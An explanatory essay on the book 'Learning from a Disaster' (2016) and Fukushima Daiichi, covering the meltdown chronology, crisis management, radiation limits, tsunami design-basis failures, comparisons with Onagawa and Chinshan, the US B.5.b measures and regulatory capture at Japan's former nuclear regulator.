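# Learning from a Disaster (2016): Fukushima's lessons for nuclear regulators and their use in AI governance

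## The book and the accident it studies

*Learning from a Disaster*, published by Stanford University Press in 2016, is a collection of essays on the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant in north-eastern Japan. The accident began on 11 March 2011, when an earthquake and tsunami cut off the plant's electricity. Three reactors melted down, and more than 100,000 people had to leave their homes. It was the worst accident at a nuclear power plant since Chernobyl in 1986.

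Edward Blandford, a nuclear engineer, and Scott Sagan, a political scientist, edited *Learning from a Disaster*. They and nine other Japanese and American authors come from several disciplines, including history and physics. Stanford's page on the book also lists practitioners among the contributors, such as a former president of Japan's Nuclear Material Control Center and a security analyst from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States.

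By 2016 several commissions had already examined the causes of the accident. In his introduction to the book, Sagan instead asks the contributors to work out what governments and the nuclear industry should have learned from Fukushima and what they did learn. He also complains that most earlier studies came from people with settled views on nuclear power. Critics stressed how much worse things could have been and credited luck, while advocates stressed that the nuclear accident killed nobody immediately. Sagan's contributors range from strong advocates to sceptics, and he thinks their disagreement is almost inevitable. He borrows an example from the organisation theorists James March, Lee Sproull and Michal Tamuz, in which a pilot's narrow escape from a collision is evidence both that the danger is real and that pilots can avoid it. Sagan himself judges that the disaster could very easily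 have been much worse, although good decisions in Tokyo and at the plant helped to contain it.

Sagan nonetheless calls the accident a man-made disaster. TEPCO (the Tokyo Electric Power Company, which ran the plant) had ignored recommendations for stronger tsunami protection, and Japanese officials had chosen not to copy safety measures that the United States adopted after the attacks of September 2001. He also cites a Japanese habit of putting group harmony before awkward questions. That explanation needs some care, because Yukiya Amano, then head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), wrote in his foreword to the agency's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015) that some of the contributing factors "were not unique to Japan".

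### Terms and institutions

Nuclear safety means preventing accidents and limiting their harm, while nuclear security means preventing, detecting and responding to theft, sabotage and attack. Sagan wants the book to cover both because terrorists or a malicious insider could, in theory, have caused the same accident as the tsunami did. Engineers build a plant to withstand a set of events, each of a stated severity, called the design basis. The plant may have no working defence against anything worse.

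In 2011 TEPCO operated Fukushima Daiichi and the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) regulated it. NISA was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which also promoted nuclear power. This arrangement created an obvious risk of regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the industry it oversees instead of the public. In 2012 the independent commission of Japan's parliament, the Diet, concluded that capture had occurred.

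The safety myth was the belief that a severe nuclear accident could not happen in Japan. The country's nuclear industry and government promoted this belief, and Sagan says they did so to get local communities to accept reactors. A separate, civilian-led inquiry made the myth central to its explanation of the accident. The inquiry's definition, quoted by International House of Japan (2026), a Tokyo foundation, has two layers. The first is a social taboo on the subject of nuclear risk, and beneath it are the interests of the "nuclear power village", the organisations that promoted nuclear power.

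The myth had practical effects. For example, when Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission reviewed the design guidelines for nuclear plants in 1990, it explicitly ruled out any need to consider a prolonged loss of AC power, according to the publisher's summary of the book by that inquiry, the Independent Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident. Fukushima Daiichi lost its AC power for days in 2011.

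### From earthquake to meltdown

Kenji Kushida, a Stanford researcher on Japan, narrates the first days of the accident in the book's opening chapter. The IAEA's official account supplies the detailed chronology.

The magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck at 14:46. Three of the plant's six reactors, Units 1 to 3, were running, and they shut down automatically. Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a shutdown, and most of the systems that remove this heat need electricity to run or to be controlled. The earthquake had cut every outside power line, but emergency diesel generators started within about a minute. So far, everything had gone roughly as the designers intended.

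The first tsunami wave reached the plant about 40 minutes after the earthquake. It rose 4 to 5 metres, and the sea walls, designed for a tsunami of at most 5.5 metres, kept it out. (Sagan says the wall was 10 metres high.) A second wave of 14 to 15 metres came about ten minutes later. It wrecked the seawater pumps on the shore and flooded the buildings that held the generators and electrical panels. Only one of the thirteen diesel generators kept running, an air-cooled one at Unit 6 that stood above the water. Units 1 to 5 lost all AC power, which engineers call a station blackout.

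The plant had eight hours of battery power for this situation. But the water reached the batteries too, and Units 1, 2 and 4 lost DC power within about fifteen minutes. The lights and instruments went dead in the control room that Units 1 and 2 shared. The US National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident for Improving Safety* (2014) describes the operators reading their emergency manuals by flashlight and finding nothing they could use. The manuals were written for a control room with working instruments and did not cover a loss of all power.

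The Japan Meteorological Agency forecast a 3-metre tsunami at 14:49 and raised this to 6 metres at 15:15. It forecast 10 metres or more only at 15:30, after the first wave had arrived. The site superintendent, Masao Yoshida, heard the first two forecasts on the television news.

Unit 1 failed first. Its backup cooling came from an isolation condenser, which passes steam from the reactor through a tank of cold water and lets the condensed water run back by gravity. Just before the tsunami, the operators had paused it, as their procedures required, because it was cooling the reactor too fast. Then the power failed. The condenser's control circuit was designed to treat a loss of its own power as a burst pipe and close the valves, and nobody could reach the two valves inside the containment, the sealed vessel around the reactor. At first the operators thought the condenser was working. According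 to the National Research Council, the operators were sure by about 18:30 that it was not, but staff at the emergency centre on the same site did not fully understand this until about 23:50. By then the fuel was probably already damaged.

Crews got fresh water into Unit 1 from a fire engine at 04:00 the next morning, by the IAEA's timings. They also had to vent steam from the containment before the pressure burst it, which meant sending people into a dark and radioactive building to turn valves by hand. This took until the early afternoon. Overheated fuel rods react with water to make hydrogen, and at 15:36 hydrogen that had leaked into the reactor building exploded. The blast wrecked a seawater hose line and a power connection that crews had finished minutes before.

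Unit 3 still had batteries, so its operators could read their instruments and run steam-driven cooling pumps for a day and a half. Early on 13 March they shut down the last of these pumps, which they feared was about to break, and planned to switch to a diesel fire pump. The fire pump could only push water in at low pressure, but the valves that should have lowered the pressure did not open, and it rose too high for the pump. Workers took batteries from their own cars to get the valves working. The core went without cooling for more than four hours according to the IAEA, and more than six according to the National Research Council, which also doubts that the fire pump would have been strong enough even if the valves had opened. The building exploded on 14 March.

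Unit 2 had better luck at first, because its operators had started its cooling system just before the power failed. The valves stayed open, and the system ran for almost three days, though nobody could control it. It failed around 13:00 on 14 March, two hours after the explosion at Unit 3 had disabled Unit 2's venting line. Unit 2's containment failed without ever being vented. Early on 15 March Unit 4's building exploded too, although its reactor held no fuel. About 650 people left for a neighbouring plant, and 50 to 70 stayed.

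Trouble at each unit made the next one harder to deal with, and the IAEA notes that planners had never considered several reactors at one site failing together. The margin was narrow at Units 5 and 6, which both relied on the one surviving generator and reached a stable shutdown on 20 March.

The government widened its orders to the public in steps:

| Time | Event at the plant | Order to the public |
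|---|---|---|
| 11 March, 20:50 | Cooling of Units 1 and 2 unconfirmed | Leave within 2 km (order from Fukushima Prefecture) |
| 11 March, 21:23 | TEPCO staff predict that Unit 2's fuel will soon be uncovered | Leave within 3 km, stay indoors within 10 km |
| 12 March, 05:44 | High pressure in Unit 1, radiation rising at the gate | Leave within 10 km |
| 12 March, 18:25 | Three hours after the Unit 1 explosion | Leave within 20 km |
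| 15 March, 11:00 | Highest radiation reading so far at the gate | Stay indoors from 20 to 30 km |
| 25 March | Crews still working to restore power at Units 3 and 4 | Voluntary evacuation advised from 20 to 30 km |

The 21:23 order was based on the mistaken belief that Unit 2 was in danger. Unit 2's cooling was working that night, and the reactor in danger was Unit 1. The order still protected people because the two units are on the same site.

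Many evacuees still had not returned home in 2015. The IAEA found no early health effects from radiation, and the United Nations' scientific committee on radiation expected no discernible increase in radiation-related illness among the public. The committee considered the damage to mental and social well-being the most important health effect.

### Who was in charge

Nobumasa Akiyama's chapter in Blandford and Sagan's *Learning from a Disaster* is about the people who had to direct the response. He writes in the abstract that political leaders and technical experts miscommunicated, that the institutions meant to support the leaders did not work as described in the government's and TEPCO's crisis manuals, and that poor risk assessment kept the leaders from reacting as events unfolded. He blames all three failures on the safety myth and regulatory capture.

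The official accounts show in detail how the manuals failed. Officials were supposed to coordinate the response from an off-site centre 5 km from the plant, but staff struggled to reach it over damaged and congested roads, only a satellite link worked, and radiation forced everyone out on 14 March. Officials were also supposed to base evacuation decisions on a computer model of radiation doses, but the model needed data on the release from the plant, which the plant could not send without power. Japan had separate plans for natural disasters and nuclear emergencies, with nothing to coordinate the two. These failures fit Akiyama's explanation well, because officials who believe that a severe accident cannot happen have little reason to check that their emergency plans would work during one.

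Shorenstein APARC's *Japan's Fukushima Nuclear Disaster*, a Stanford announcement of a talk by Kushida, adds details from his research: TEPCO's president and chairman were both absent for nearly a full day, the crisis headquarters in the prime minister's office could not at first receive mobile phone signals or faxes, and dozens of emergency power trucks reached the plant but could not connect to the reactors.

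Messages also changed meaning as people relayed them. On 13 March a TEPCO manager who had attended a meeting at the prime minister's office told Yoshida by phone that those present were inclined to keep using fresh water for as long as possible. Yoshida took this as an order and had his crews switch Unit 3's hoses, which were ready to pump seawater, back to a freshwater tank. The mix-up may have made little difference, because the reactor's pressure was too high for the fire engines to inject water until after 09:00. In another call, a TEPCO executive at the prime minister's office asked Yoshida to stop pumping seawater into Unit 1, but he continued.

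Prime Minister Naoto Kan's micromanagement may have contributed to the confusion. In Sagan's summary, Akiyama sees a mismatch between that micromanagement and the weak flow of information between the government, TEPCO and the plant. The civilian-led inquiry also pointed to the risk of micromanagement, according to International House of Japan's review of the investigations. An interviewee from that inquiry, quoted in Kingston's *Mismanaging Risk and the Fukushima Nuclear Crisis*, compared Kan's team to children playing soccer who all chase the ball.

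Kushida disagrees. In *The Fukushima Nuclear Disaster and the DPJ*, a paper on Kan's party, the Democratic Party of Japan, he concludes that Kan's leadership was beneficial on balance, because Kan took control where nobody clearly had it and fixed several of the information problems. The Diet commission's findings, as reported by the National Research Council, give this view some support. They say the central government stepped in partly because it believed it was not getting accurate and timely information. So at least some of the micromanagement was a response to the breakdown that Akiyama describes. Both men also trace the trouble to arrangements that predated the accident, and the evidence for this is much firmer than the evidence about Kan's personal performance.

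### Radiation limits and public trust

Toshihiro Higuchi's chapter covers what the government told people about radiation. The key tool was the reference level, a target dose that guides decisions on protection and clean-up. The national government took charge of decontamination within 20 km of the plant and wherever residents might receive a dose of more than 20 millisieverts (mSv) in the first year. Its long-term goal was 1 mSv a year or less above the natural background.

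Higuchi argues in his abstract that the government used these numbers, from evacuation through to decontamination, in a way that left no room for backup plans or for citizens' own informed choices. Sagan calls this problem "goal displacement", in which officials pick a number to stand for safety and then make reaching it the aim, whatever the local conditions. According to Higuchi, the government then lowered the levels to win back public trust and realised too late that it could not deliver what it had promised. Sagan dates the adjustment of the limits to before the accident, but that is hard to reconcile with Higuchi's abstract or with the IAEA's account, in which Japan had no clean-up policy until August 2011.

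The IAEA's findings support Higuchi on the cost. Japan's target was at the low end of the international range, and a lower target means more contaminated soil and debris to remove and store, at greater expense. The effect on trust is harder to measure, but Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *Gray area* gives an example. As the government lifted evacuation orders in places where the dose had fallen below 20 mSv a year, a landowner named Shimakage asked why the 1 mSv guideline that held in the rest of Japan did not apply to Fukushima. Officials could answer that 1 mSv was a long-term goal and 20 mSv a threshold for return, but residents might understandably see this as a broken promise.

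Sagan goes further in his summary of the chapter and says that the evacuation rules exposed local people to dangerous levels of radiation. This is hard to reconcile with the IAEA's finding that doses to the public were low. Higuchi's case is stronger as an argument about who gets to decide what risk is acceptable. He made that argument earlier in *Exposure to Low-Dose Radiation*, a short article about an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954 whose fallout hit a Japanese tuna boat. The US government called the health damage from its tests negligible and asked for a United Nations scientific committee to look into it. In 1958 the committee reported that there was no reason to tolerate the risk. Higuchi concluded that an "acceptable" dose means nothing unless the people at risk accept it.

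His remedy in the book is to decentralise decisions and make officials accountable for them. That suits a clean-up that lasts for years, when residents have time to weigh radiation exposure against losing a home or a farm. It is less useful on the first night, when nobody can consult a town about its preferences. For those hours the IAEA recommends almost the opposite, with protective actions that are fixed in advance and begin as soon as conditions at the plant reach a set threshold.

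## Why the plant was unprotected, and how safety and security interact

Fukushima Daiichi's engineers had prepared the plant for a wave less than half as high as the one that flooded it. They had worked from a design basis, as nuclear engineers everywhere do. Much of the debate about the accident's causes is about whether TEPCO used this method badly or whether the method itself makes such mistakes more likely.

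### How a design basis works

Engineers begin by deciding which events are credible at a site. They might include earthquakes and floods but exclude a meteorite strike. They then assign each credible event a severity, such as a wave of a certain height, and use it to set requirements for the height of the ground, the strength of the walls and the position of the pumps. They set no requirements for events they have judged not credible.

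US regulations require engineers to start from the most severe natural events on record for the site and its surroundings, then add a margin because the records are imprecise and cover a limited period. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Going Beyond the Design Basis Event* takes this description from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's task force on Fukushima, which listed the choice of event as one of the approach's weaknesses.

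Plants often survive more than their design basis. *Why Fukushima Was Preventable* (Acton and Hibbs, 2012), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, lists several cases. A storm surge flooded part of the Blayais plant in France in 1999, a tsunami flooded pumps at Madras in India in 2004, and earthquakes exceeded the design basis at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa in Japan in 2007 and North Anna in Virginia in 2011. All the reactors that were running shut down safely. Lyman (2011) warns against counting on this. Floods can have what engineers call a cliff-edge effect, in which a slightly higher water level causes a sudden failure. A building that shakes a little harder than its designers planned for will probably stand, but a few more centimetres of water can get over the sill of a generator room and disable the generators.

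In the abstract of "The Accident That Could Never Happen", his chapter in Blandford and Sagan, Gregory Wyss says two fallacies led many of the plant's designers, operators and regulators to believe that a tsunami of this size was not credible. He says both are common in the development and application of design bases. He draws eight lessons for safety and three for security, meant for all facilities where an accident would be catastrophic. The abstract does not spell out the fallacies or the lessons. The plant's history contains at least one error in developing the design basis and one in applying it, though these may not be the fallacies Wyss has in mind.

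### How TEPCO chose its wave

The original design-basis tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi was 3.1 metres high, the height of a wave that reached that coast in 1960 after an earthquake in Chile. TEPCO put the seawater intake buildings 4 metres above sea level and the main buildings at 10 metres. The natural ground had been higher, and the American Nuclear Society mentions a debate after the accident about why the authorities let TEPCO lower the site to a level more convenient for its port.

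In 2002 the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published a method for calculating how high a tsunami would reach, and TEPCO voluntarily raised its own figure for the plant to 5.7 metres. TEPCO's *Background concerning the Evaluation of Safety of Wave Sources* (2011) lists the improvements that followed, including raised pumps and watertight buildings. Acton and Hibbs write that NISA neither reviewed the calculation nor updated the plant's licence.

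The new figure was still far too low, mainly because TEPCO's simulations assumed a much smaller earthquake than the one that struck. By then, researchers had found sediment layers showing that massive tsunamis hit the region about once every thousand years, most recently in 869. One catalogue lists twelve tsunamis of more than 10 metres in and around Japan since 1498. Under IAEA guidance, operators should protect plants against events that may happen only once in ten thousand years, so the plant clearly should have been protected against a thousand-year tsunami.

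In 2008 TEPCO staff eventually simulated a repeat of the 869 earthquake, and the preliminary results reportedly suggested that a 9-metre wave could run up the slope to more than 15 metres. TEPCO said it was not convinced the simulations were reliable and intended to pursue them with the civil engineers' society, but it apparently never did. It told NISA about the results on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

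Acton and Hibbs also accuse TEPCO of not modelling the run-up properly. TEPCO replied that it had evaluated run-up with the society's method and had needed no countermeasures because the water would not reach the ground around Units 1 to 4 (Carnegie Endowment, 2012). This defence is weak because the calculation started from the same small wave.

The regulators and TEPCO misapplied the design basis by assuming they didn't need to plan for a higher wave, so the plant's safety depended on one estimate. NAIIC, the Diet commission, found that they had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut all power.

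Researchers disagree about how harshly to judge that estimate. *Study says Fukushima disaster was preventable* (2015) reports that Costas Synolakis and Utku Kânoğlu attribute it to "arrogance and ignorance", among other things. Acton and Hibbs are more cautious. They note that government seismologists had expected a magnitude 7.5 earthquake off that coast, not a 9.0, and say only that better practice "might" have revealed the danger. Their caution seems fair for the years before 2008, but it is harder to justify for the three years when TEPCO had a simulation that gave roughly the right answer.

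TEPCO could have protected the plant without predicting the wave correctly. The Tokai-2 plant, about 160 km to the south, shows that a small amount of work might have been enough. Its owner was partway through making two seawater pump pits watertight when the tsunami came. Water entered the pit where workers had not yet sealed the gaps around the pipes, and the plant lost one emergency generator. The finished pit stayed dry, which saved the other two generators.

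At Fukushima Daiichi, TEPCO had installed the generators and batteries low in the buildings to protect them from earthquakes. Safety experts told Acton and Hibbs that higher ground would have been just as safe if the equipment stood on an earthquake-resistant platform. However, NAIIC thought the earthquake itself might have caused a small coolant leak at Unit 1, in which case flood protection alone might not have been enough there.

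### Eighty-nine coastal plants

Phillip Lipscy, Kenji Kushida and Trevor Incerti wanted to know whether Japan was unusual. Their chapter in Blandford and Sagan follows their journal article, *The Fukushima disaster and Japan's nuclear plant vulnerability in comparative perspective* (2013). They first compared the Japanese plants that the tsunami hit, and concluded that three things had mattered most early in the crisis:

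- the elevation of the plant
- the elevation of its sea wall
- the location of the backup generators, and whether they were protected from water

They then collected the same information for 89 coastal plants around the world and compared it with the heights that waves had historically reached near each one. The comparison takes account of hazard as well as protection, because a low plant on a calm coast may be safer than a high plant on a dangerous one.

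Japanese plants were relatively unprotected by international standards, although protection varied considerably within Japan and elsewhere. At several Japanese plants, the average historical tsunami was higher than the sea wall, the plant and the emergency generators. Fukushima Daiichi was not the most exposed plant. Older plants were particularly unprotected, as were those of the largest utilities (in Japan, TEPCO, Kansai Electric and Chubu Electric).

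The United States had the second-largest number of inadequately protected plants. The most exposed were Salem and Hope Creek on the Delaware River, Millstone in Connecticut and Seabrook in New Hampshire. A wave of a little over 3 metres would threaten the two Delaware plants. However, US plants have generally had watertight backup power since the security upgrades that followed the September 2001 attacks, and hurricanes give more warning than earthquakes.

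The ranking is hard to interpret because written accounts of tsunamis go back about 2,000 years in East Asia but only about 350 in the United States. A longer record will usually contain a higher wave, so Japan may look worse partly because its record is longer. The three researchers conclude that the data understate the American risk, which can also be true. The American Nuclear Society says a comparable disaster should not happen in the United States because its plants are designed for the worst natural events of the last 10,000 years. The short American record makes that assurance harder to accept, since events in most of that period have to be estimated.

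The finding about large utilities is the most relevant to regulatory capture, since a bigger company has more power to resist its regulator, but the data are not enough to show that this happened. Japan had only 17 nuclear sites, and three companies account for the pattern among its large utilities. If those companies also built early, age could explain much of the apparent effect of size. Age could matter because engineers once knew less about tsunamis, or because nobody made owners improve old plants as knowledge grew. Data on elevations and wave heights alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

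### Onagawa and Fukushima Daiichi

Comparing Fukushima Daiichi with Onagawa reveals a little more about the causes. Tohoku Electric Power's Onagawa plant lies 120 km north of Fukushima Daiichi, according to UN News' *Japanese nuclear plant ‘remarkably undamaged’ in earthquake* (2012). It was the nuclear plant nearest to the epicentre, and the IAEA's mission report (2012) concludes that no nuclear plant had ever experienced stronger shaking. All three reactors at Onagawa shut down safely.

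The comparison is useful because the two companies started from almost the same forecast. Tohoku Electric expected a tsunami of about 3 metres when it designed Onagawa's first unit. But its engineers also considered the tsunamis of 869 and 1611, whose heights nobody knew, and chose a site level of 14.8 metres to leave enough margin. The table also includes Chinshan in Taiwan, which Acton and Hibbs describe as essentially the same design as Fukushima Daiichi's Units 2 and 3. Each plant's heights are relative to a local reference level, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

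| Plant | Tsunami expected at design | Level of main site | Age | Outcome in March 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fukushima Daiichi | 3.1 m | 10 m | First unit started in 1971 | Three meltdowns |
| Onagawa | About 3 m | 14.8 m | First unit started in 1984 | Limited flooding, safe shutdown |
| Chinshan | 10.73 m | 12 m | Built in the 1970s | Not affected |

Kiyoshi Kurokawa, who chaired the Diet commission, and Najmedin Meshkati, who advised the American study of the accident, credit Tohoku Electric's safety culture (Kurokawa and Meshkati, 2021). They stress that its plant and TEPCO's had the same weak regulator, but that Tohoku Electric kept learning from earthquakes and tsunamis elsewhere while TEPCO ignored the warnings. Because the plants shared a regulator, bad regulation alone can't have made the accident inevitable. This doesn't clear the regulator, since a regulator is doing little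 if safety depends on which company owns the plant.

Kurokawa and Meshkati also say that the reactors at Onagawa and Fukushima Daiichi were of the same vintage, which is not quite right. Onagawa's first unit started 13 years after Fukushima Daiichi's, and its other two started in 1995 and 2002, so better knowledge could explain some of the difference. Chinshan suggests that age was not decisive, since its engineers in the 1970s allowed for a much higher wave and put two backup gas turbines at 22 metres. A wave like the one at Fukushima would probably have reached Chinshan's main buildings but not those turbines. Location may also explain Onagawa's protection, because the old tsunamis had hit its own coast. Two plants are too few to separate the effects of culture, age and local knowledge.

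Onagawa also survived by a narrower margin than its reputation suggests. It lost four of its five outside power lines, and an electrical fault cut Unit 1 off from the fifth, so that unit needed its diesel generators. At Unit 2, seawater disabled one of the two trains of a cooling system and threatened the second. Watertight doors made this worse because they were designed to keep water out of a room, not to hold it in. Tohoku Electric has since adopted a design-basis tsunami of 23.1 metres and built a sea wall that rises to 29 metres.

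### Protection against accidents and attacks

The accident also showed the world, including potential saboteurs, that cooling a reactor depends on power lines, generators, electrical panels and seawater pumps. Some of this equipment stood outside the heavily built reactor buildings. The abstract of Kaoru Naito's chapter in Blandford and Sagan mentions additional security threats that came to light after the accident and describes Japan's measures against them. Naito wants safety and security specialists to coordinate more closely.

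Some measures plainly serve both aims. German plants, for instance, have at least two emergency generators protected against external impacts. A bunker does the same job whether the danger is a flood, an aircraft or a bomb, as long as its builders have made it watertight as well as strong. Safety and security engineers may nonetheless work from separate design bases, one listing accidents and natural hazards and the other listing kinds of attackers. Wyss argues that these can either reinforce or obstruct one another, and that designers should settle the conflicts from the outset. He places this within an emerging discipline called "Safety, Safeguards, and Security by Design". (Safeguards are checks that nobody is diverting nuclear material to weapons.)

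*Nuclear Safety and Security After 3-11* (Hayes, 2012) discusses spent fuel, a case where safety and security conflict. Operators keep spent fuel in pools next to the reactors, so a reactor accident can endanger the pool too. This was a serious worry at Unit 4, where the fuel was in the pool when the building exploded. Moving the fuel away from the reactors would reduce that danger but could leave it more exposed to attack. Both concerns are valid, so somebody has to weigh the two risks together.

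Secrecy causes a less visible conflict between safety and security. Security officials have good reason to hide how a plant would cope with an attack, but safety improves when operators and regulators tell each other what works. In the next example, secrecy hindered this sharing.

### The B.5.b measures

After the attacks of September 2001, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued a security order to the country's nuclear plants. Its subsection B.5.b required operators to prepare to keep the fuel cool even if they lost large parts of a plant to fire or explosion, for example after an aircraft strike. In practice this meant portable pumps and power supplies, and procedures for operating equipment by hand.

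The order required operators to assume that the damage had already happened and work out what to do next. Unlike a design basis, it did not require them to decide whether a particular event was credible or how severe it would be, so the plans were useful against causes that nobody had listed. A tsunami that destroys the electrical panels leaves operators with many of the same problems as a fire that does so. Since 1988, the United States had already required plants to withstand a loss of all AC power for four to eight hours. European experts whom Acton and Hibbs interviewed said that Fukushima Daiichi probably met that standard.

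Japan knew about B.5.b, and a US safety expert told Acton and Hibbs that the American government had encouraged Japan to adopt similar measures. NAIIC found that NISA did not pass the measures on to TEPCO, and concluded that the accident "may have been preventable" if NISA had done so and TEPCO had acted on them. Kazuto Suzuki's chapter in Blandford and Sagan treats the episode as one of Japan's main failures to learn from abroad.

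It is less certain how much the measures would have helped. The American expert thought that upgrades that inspectors saw at some US plants after the accident might have saved the Fukushima reactors. A Japanese executive also thought US plants had substantially reinforced their power supplies. But Acton and Hibbs note that the benefit is debatable, partly because little about the measures is public. Keeping the details from attackers also prevents outsiders from checking whether the measures work.

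The accident suggests that the benefit of B.5.b would have varied by reactor. The case for it is strongest at Unit 3, where cooling ran for more than a day. Spare batteries, a suitable portable pump and a rehearsed procedure would have directly addressed the operators' later trouble with the valves and the fire pump. Unit 2 had almost three days of cooling, although explosions at neighboring units wrecked some of the preparations there.

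It is much more doubtful that B.5.b measures would have helped at Unit 1. NISA and TEPCO both estimated that its fuel was already being damaged three to four hours after the earthquake, and most of the first hour had passed before the tsunami struck. The operators also spent almost three hours without working instruments. A crew with B.5.b training might have known to check the isolation condenser at once and open its valves, but two of those valves were out of reach inside the containment. Crews would also have had to lay hoses in the dark, through debris, for several reactors at once, whereas a plan for an aircraft strike might assume that most of the site was intact.

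According to Acton and Hibbs, emergency measures of this kind have a realistic chance of working only if staff prepare them in advance, practise them extensively and can carry them out with local resources alone. TEPCO met none of these conditions in 2011. Buying the equipment would therefore not have been enough, and a regulator that adopted B.5.b without making operators practise might have gained very little. With serious preparation, Japan would have had a good chance of saving Units 2 and 3. It might still have lost Unit 1, and a single meltdown would have been a grave accident, though considerably smaller than the one that happened.

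## Why the old regulator did not learn, and what its replacement changed

NISA could have questioned TEPCO's tsunami estimate and passed the B.5.b measures on, but it did neither. The Diet commission attributed these failures to regulatory capture in *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (National Diet of Japan, 2012). Its ten members included a seismologist, a former chief prosecutor and a science journalist. *Examining Regulatory Capture* (Kurokawa and Ninomiya, 2018) reports that they held about 900 hours of interviews and hearings with more than 1,000 people. Kurokawa chaired the commission, so he is well informed about its work but not neutral.

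### How capture worked

The economist George Stigler set out the theory of regulatory capture in 1971. Suzuki, in *Creating the “shape of this country”*, explains capture mainly as a problem of knowledge. An operator knows its plant better than the regulator does, and it can use this advantage to control the regulator, weaken rules or have them applied in ways that benefit it.

Japan's utilities also acted together through the Federation of Electric Power Companies. The commission found that the federation lobbied the regulators for them and promoted the same views in universities. TEPCO used the federation to oppose new requirements because it feared they would interfere with its operations and weaken its position in lawsuits.

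The regulators had their own reasons to go along with this. If they tightened a rule after years of upholding the safety myth, opponents of nuclear power could argue that the plants had always been unsafe and ask a court to close them. The commission concluded that regulators and operators had a "mutual interest" in avoiding shutdowns and lawsuits, and that they repeatedly avoided, compromised or postponed anything that threatened to stop a reactor.

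Asia Pacific Initiative's *10-year Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2022) describes the same trap from inside the regulator. It is the English edition of the civilian-led inquiry's follow-up, which Suzuki chaired, and was first published in Japanese in early 2021. Officials had to keep their policy consistent with past decisions. Even when they added new knowledge to a guideline, they could not press the owners of existing plants to follow it, because they would have had to admit that the earlier approvals were inadequate.

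So NISA was protecting its own record as well as the industry. Taking a regulator out of the ministry that promotes nuclear power, as the later reform did, does not remove the motive to protect its record, because any regulator that has approved a plant has a stake in that plant looking safe.

### The earthquake guideline

The clearest documented case began in 2006, when the Nuclear Safety Commission revised its 1981 guide to earthquake-resistant design. NISA asked operators to do "back-checks", comparing their existing plants with the new guide. A back-check is much weaker than a backfit, which legally obliges the owner to bring an old plant up to the new standard. Japan had no law requiring backfits.

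Kurokawa and Ninomiya recount that TEPCO submitted interim reports in 2009 showing that Units 1 to 4 at Fukushima Daiichi had very limited protection against earthquakes. The final report was due that June, but TEPCO decided internally to postpone it until January 2016. NISA knew that the plant needed reinforcement, but it tacitly accepted the delay and left the work to TEPCO's discretion. TEPCO had not reinforced Units 1 to 3 by the time of the accident.

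NISA's weak legal powers explain part of this, since it could not simply have ordered the work, but they don't explain why it let a report run six and a half years late. The commission also thought that capture had weakened the guide, and cited the "neutering" of the revisions as an example.

It is harder to say whether the delay contributed to the meltdowns. The commission suspected earthquake damage at Unit 1 based on indirect evidence, and TEPCO blames the tsunami alone. But the 2006 guide covered tsunamis as well as shaking, and TEPCO had simulated the 869 earthquake a year before the original deadline. If the regulator had insisted on that deadline, TEPCO might have had to defend its old figure while there was still time to protect the generators.

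### Learning from other countries

Capture explains why NISA resisted costly changes at home. Suzuki's chapter in Blandford and Sagan examines Japan's related failure to take up lessons from abroad. In the chapter's abstract, he argues that the country's nuclear safety system was isolated from international standards and did not reflect newer safety practices. His cases are the B.5.b measures, industry's role in nuclear safety in other countries, and the IAEA's peer reviews, in which foreign experts assess a country's arrangements.

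He names four causes:

- the safety myth
- a weak sense of security, which presumably refers to attacks
- a complex administrative structure
- confused responsibilities

Before 2012, several ministries shared responsibility for nuclear regulation, and two separate laws governed the safety of power plants. Private companies ran the plants to carry out a national policy, and it was unclear whether the state or the company would be held responsible for an accident. A warning from abroad could therefore reach several offices without any of them having to act on it.

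Other countries had also failed to learn. Blandford and May (2012), in *Lessons Learned from “Lessons Learned”*, reviewed the accidents at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania (1979), Chernobyl and Fukushima, along with some less serious events. All three accidents had precursors, often at another plant or in another country. At Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open. Valves of this kind had failed eleven other times, but the industry had not shared the experience. Before Chernobyl, events at the Leningrad plant in 1975 and at Ignalina in Lithuania in 1983 had pointed to faults in the reactor's design, but the people who received the information did not understand how serious it was.

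The 1999 flood at the Blayais nuclear plant in France was a warning for Fukushima. A month before the flood, the plant's annual safety report had announced a plan to raise its sea walls, but the owner, EdF, had delayed the work. After the flood, EdF and its advisers spent seven years on a review, and improvements to flood protection at French plants cost about €110 million. Blandford and May think TEPCO could have learned from this to protect its backup power better and to rehearse what to do in a flood.

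Of Blandford and May's examples, the American one counts most against blaming Fukushima on Japan's institutions alone. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that corrosion had eaten a football-sized hole into the lid of the reactor vessel. In places only a steel liner about a centimetre thick was holding in the reactor's coolant. Other countries had already had trouble with similar parts, but few people in the US industry or at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission knew about it, and some who did wrongly decided that it did not apply to American plants. Since the 1970s, the Commission had been separate from the agency that promoted nuclear power. Blandford and May conclude that a strong, independent regulator is necessary for safety but not sufficient.

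According to Blandford and May, people outside the country where an accident happens tend to reassure themselves that they build their reactors differently, that they run them differently, or that they understand the physics. Companies adopted lessons that made their plants run more efficiently, such as standardised procedures, more often than lessons that cost money now to avoid an uncertain disaster.

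This is short-sighted because an event that looks negligible to one owner is quite likely to happen somewhere in the industry. A plant that runs for 60 years has roughly a 6 per cent chance of experiencing a once-in-a-thousand-years event. For ten such plants, on coasts far enough apart for the events to be independent, the chance that at least one plant experiences such an event is 1 − 0.999⁶⁰⁰, or about 45 per cent. Most of what an owner can learn about rare events therefore has to come from other people's plants.

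Blandford and May put the cost of Fukushima at $30 billion to $100 billion and suggest that about $1 billion of well-chosen precautions could have reduced some of the worst consequences. A 6 per cent chance of losing $30 billion is an expected loss of $1.8 billion, so even at the low estimate, the precautions would have paid for themselves if they prevented a little over half of the damage. This calculation ignores discounting for future losses and assumes that TEPCO would have picked the right precautions.

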